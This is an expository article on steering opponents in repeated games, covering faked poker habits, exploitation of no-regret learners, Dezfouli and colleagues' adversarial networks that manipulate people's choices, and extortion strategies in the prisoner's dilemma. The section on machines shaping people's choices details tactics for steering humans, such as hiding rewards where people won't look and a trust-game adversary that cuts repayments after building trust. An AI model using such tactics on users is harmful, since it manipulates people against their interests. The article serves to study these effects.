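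People seem less willing to steer each other than to steer a computer. In a similar market experiment between people, the average quantity was about 9% below the equilibrium, while people facing computers averaged 33% above it. Dürsch and colleagues suggest that people may care about treating a human opponent fairly, fear retaliation, or expect a person to be harder to fool.

### Feigning a weakness at poker

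A poker player can steer an opponent by pretending to have a habit. Ganzfried and Sun describe a player who starts out very cautious, then becomes aggressive once they suspect the opponent has begun to exploit this caution.

Suppose Bob always plays second in Kuhn poker and folds every Queen to a bet. He loses nothing by this until Alice notices the habit. As before, she can then gain 1/6 of a chip a hand by betting every Jack, passing at first with every King and calling with only a third of her Queens. But when Alice passes at first and later shows a King, Bob can tell that she has changed her strategy, because at equilibrium she bets every King. He starts calling with all his Queens and gains 1/3 of a chip a hand over equilibrium play until she changes back. If Alice exploits him for 20 hands before he switches, and then takes 20 hands to notice, Bob on average loses 3.3 chips and then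 gains 6.7.

The habit Bob chooses to fake matters. If he called every bet with a Jack to mislead Alice, he would lose 1/6 of a chip per hand even before she reacted.

An opponent can mislead a program without planning to. Ganzfried and Sun point out that chance alone can make an ordinary player look cautious, and that the player may then notice and start to take advantage of it. Unless the program has limited its exploitability, responding to the apparent caution leaves it as vulnerable as a planned deception would.

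### Steering a learner that has no regret

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019), Yuan Deng, Jon Schneider and Balasubramanian Sivan asked how much an opponent can gain by steering a no-regret learner, which earns nearly as much as it would have by playing its best single action every round. They compared the opponent's earnings with what it could earn by announcing a mixed strategy, sticking to it and letting the learner play the best response.

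They showed that, under mild assumptions, the opponent can earn at least about that much per round against any no-regret learner. If the learner has only two actions, the opponent can't earn more. But if the learner has three or more, the opponent can sometimes beat the benchmark against learners, such as exponential weights, that favour whichever actions would have earned the most so far.

The game below makes such steering possible. Each cell gives the steering player's payoff first, then the learner's.

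| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The steering player profits only by playing Down when the learner plays Right, but a learner who expects Down will choose Middle. Mixing Up and Down in fixed proportions doesn't help, because the learner will choose Right over Middle only if Up has a probability of at least one half, and then Right earns the steering player at most 0 on average. So the most the steering player can earn with an announced strategy is 0.

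Suppose the steering player chooses Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the learner always plays the action that would have earned the most in total so far. Exponential weights behaves almost the same way in a very long match, once the gaps between the totals are large.

| Rounds | Steering player | Learner | Steering player earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
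| 1–500 | Up | Left | 0 | 50 |
| 501–550 | Down | Left | 0 | −50 |
| 551–1,000 | Down | Right | 900 | 0 |

After the first 500 rounds, Middle has a total of −500. Bringing that total back to zero takes 500 rounds of Down, and Right looks best to the learner for most of that time. The steering player averages 0.9 a round.

The learner ends the match with no regret, because it earned 0 in total and no single action would have earned more. But Middle would have earned 1 in each of the 450 rounds in which it played Right. A stronger standard, called no swap regret, rules out this kind of mistake. It requires that the learner couldn't have gained noticeably by replacing every use of one action with another. Deng and colleagues proved that steering a learner that meets this standard earns no more than announcing a strategy does.

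A player has much less to gain from steering a learner in a zero-sum game. In the game above, the learner lost nothing when the steering player gained 900 points, but in a zero-sum game those points would have to come from the learner. The best single action in a zero-sum game always earns the learner at least the value of the game on average, so a no-regret learner gets close to that value in a long match, however the opponent steers. The opponent could do about as well by playing an equilibrium strategy.

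Many prediction programs lack this protection, including fictitious play and a Markov model that always counters the move with the highest count. Dürsch and colleagues cite an experiment by Giorgio Coricelli in which people exploited a biased version of fictitious play in repeated zero-sum games.

Baiting an opponent can also lose more points than it gains in a zero-sum game. Suppose that after winning a round of rock-paper-scissors, Bob repeats his move half the time and plays each of the other two a quarter of the time. A machine could deliberately lose a round to trigger this habit, but it would give up 1 point for an average gain of 0.25 in the next round, so it does better to wait until Bob wins without its help.

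### Machines that shape people's choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a general method for steering people. It has three steps:

1. Record how people behave in a task when nobody is trying to steer them, and train a neural network to predict each person's next choice from what has happened so far.
2. Train a second program, the adversary, against this network. The adversary learns by trial and error which actions lead the network towards the choices the researchers want. Training it on real people would take far too many games.
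3. Test the adversary on new people. In two of the three tasks, the network follows each person's choices and passes a summary to the adversary, which decides what the person will see or receive next.

The researchers recruited the new participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. All the effects in the table were statistically significant.

| Task | People whose data trained the network | New people tested | Result |
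|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | 70% of choices went to the target square |
| Pressing a key or holding back | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 for a random order |
| Trust game, adversary seeks profit | 232 | 209 | Adversary earned more than a partner who repaid at random |
| Trust game, adversary seeks fairness | 232 | 155 | Smaller gap in earnings than with random repayments |

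In the first task, people chose between two squares 100 times and earned a cent whenever they found a reward. The adversary decided before each choice which squares would pay. It had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square, so neither was better overall, and a person with no preference would choose the target square half the time.

The adversary typically began with a run of rewards on the target square, then rewarded it only occasionally. It put the other square's rewards in rounds when the person was unlikely to choose that square. In one simulation, the player tended to try the other square once, find nothing and go back. The adversary placed a reward there right after each visit, when the player wouldn't see it.

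These tactics depended on an accurate model of the learner. The adversary trained for people steered 76% of the choices made by the network trained on people, but only 55% of those made by a simple learning algorithm. Another adversary, trained to steer that algorithm, steered 73% of its choices but only 58% of the network's.

The second task tested how well people could hold back a response. They saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for the common kind, which made up 90%, but not for the rest. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes. It had no access to anyone's responses, so it couldn't adapt to individuals. It put more of the rare shapes late in the task, when people made more mistakes, but spread them out enough that people didn't become alert to them. Errors rose by about a quarter. In both conditions, the analysis left out anyone who made 32 or more errors.

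In the trust game, the person received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could invest any amount of them with the adversary. The researchers tripled the investment, and the adversary chose how much to return. The profit-seeking adversary repaid generously at first, especially when someone had invested little, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the other adversary to equalize the two players' total earnings, which shows that the same method can steer people towards a fair result.

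An academic competition has since tested the first task on more than 3,000 participants, with the same 25 rewards on each side. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) entered a hand-written rule, described in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. It rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, and suspended this pattern if the person tried the other side. It put most of the other side's rewards where people following the pattern wouldn't find them.

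The rule steered 69.8% of choices to the target, almost the same share as the neural adversary. The next-best entry fixed all its rewards in advance and did about 5 percentage points worse, so most of the effect didn't depend on observing the individual player's choices.

Their preference earned people fewer rewards. Among those who faced the hand-written rule, people who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average, while the others found 24.6, slightly fewer than the 25 they would have found by choosing at random.

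The competition's organizers concluded instead that schedules based on quantitative models worked best, in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025). The most effective schedule used a model called CATIE, according to Technion UK (2025). The two papers probably compare different entries, because the competition had separate tracks for schedules fixed in advance and schedules that reacted to people's choices. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe an earlier paper by the organizers as covering only the fixed schedules.

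Some people are harder to steer than others. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues used much smaller neural networks, which are easier to interpret, to analyse steering in a two-option choice task and a key-pressing task. They report that people's behaviour before steering predicted how susceptible they were, with an absolute correlation of 0.60. The 36% who resisted had almost no initial preference between the options.

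None of these tasks was zero-sum. In the choice task, the adversary gave out the experimenters' money and lost nothing when a person found a reward. A machine playing rock-paper-scissors can reward a person only by losing, so the 70% success rate in the choice task doesn't mean that such a machine could steer an opponent's moves as strongly.

### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, they earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player nothing. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, but in a repeated game each player can reward or punish the other's earlier choices.

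William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that one player can use this to dictate how the two long-run scores relate to each other, whatever the other player does. They called some of these strategies extortionate because they secure an unfair share of the gains from cooperation. In the example below, Alice looks only at the last round and cooperates with the probability shown. The third column shows that probability, minus 1 if she cooperated in the last round.

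| Last round | Alice's probability of cooperating | Change from her last choice | (Alice's payoff − 1) − 3 × (Bob's payoff − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 22/26 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only Alice cooperated | 13/26 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only Bob cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Alice's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever, so the changes in the third column must average zero over a long match. Each number in the last column is 26 times the one beside it, so the last column averages zero too. Alice's average score therefore exceeds 1 by three times as much as Bob's does, and Bob can't alter that ratio.

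Alice's opponent can only change the amounts they each earn. If he always defects, both players average 1 a round. If he always cooperates, he averages 1.91 and Alice averages 3.73. An opponent who adjusts his play only to earn more will therefore learn to cooperate fully, giving Alice more than she would get if both always cooperated.

Press and Dyson proved that a longer memory wouldn't help Bob. Against an opponent who looks only at the last round, a player with a one-round memory can achieve any score that a player with a long memory can. They argued that Bob could do better only if he had a theory of mind, meaning he understood that Alice had aims of her own and might respond to what he did. He could then refuse to cooperate until she offered better terms. This would make the match resemble the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject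 the offer, leaving both with nothing.

The victim also needs time to learn what the extorter wants. Damer, Gini and Rosenschein (2019), in *The Gift Exchange Game*, studied similar strategies in a game where players take turns deciding how much each will receive. A player can extract almost the maximum payoff from an opponent who always plays the best response. But an opponent who has to discover that response through play takes longer to learn it when the demands are greedier, so greedier demands suit only a player who can wait for the profit.

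### People who refuse

Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski tested extortion on people in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014). They matched each participant with either an extortionate program or a generous one. The extortionate programs outscored all their human opponents but earned less than the generous programs. People refused to cooperate fully with the extorters, which reduced their own earnings but reduced the extorters' earnings more.

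A player can punish an extorter by refusing to give in, and will lose less than the extorter does. Under Alice's strategy in the table, she loses three points for every point Bob gives up. But if her strategy will never change, punishing her gains him nothing, and he would score more by giving in.

People's beliefs about their opponent may therefore matter a great deal. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), Zhijian Wang and colleagues reported that extortion did earn more than generosity when the match was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. After some experience, people cooperated with extortionate and generous programs at similar rates. They may have concluded that a computer wouldn't offer better terms however long they held out.

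Learning programs can refuse unfair terms too. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) illustrates why they need to with Chicken, a game where each player can yield or insist. If both yield, they get 0.5 each, and if both insist, they get nothing. If only one insists, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0.25. An opponent who insists every time can train an ordinary learner to yield for 0.25 a round. If the players took turns insisting, each would average 0.625.

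DiGiovanni and Tewari's algorithm learns to exploit or cooperate with several kinds of opponent, but switches to enforcing a fair division of the payoffs when it detects evidence that the opponent is exploiting it. An opponent who keeps trying to exploit the algorithm then earns less than one who accepts the fair division. This threat deters only opponents who can learn from it or who know about it before the game starts.
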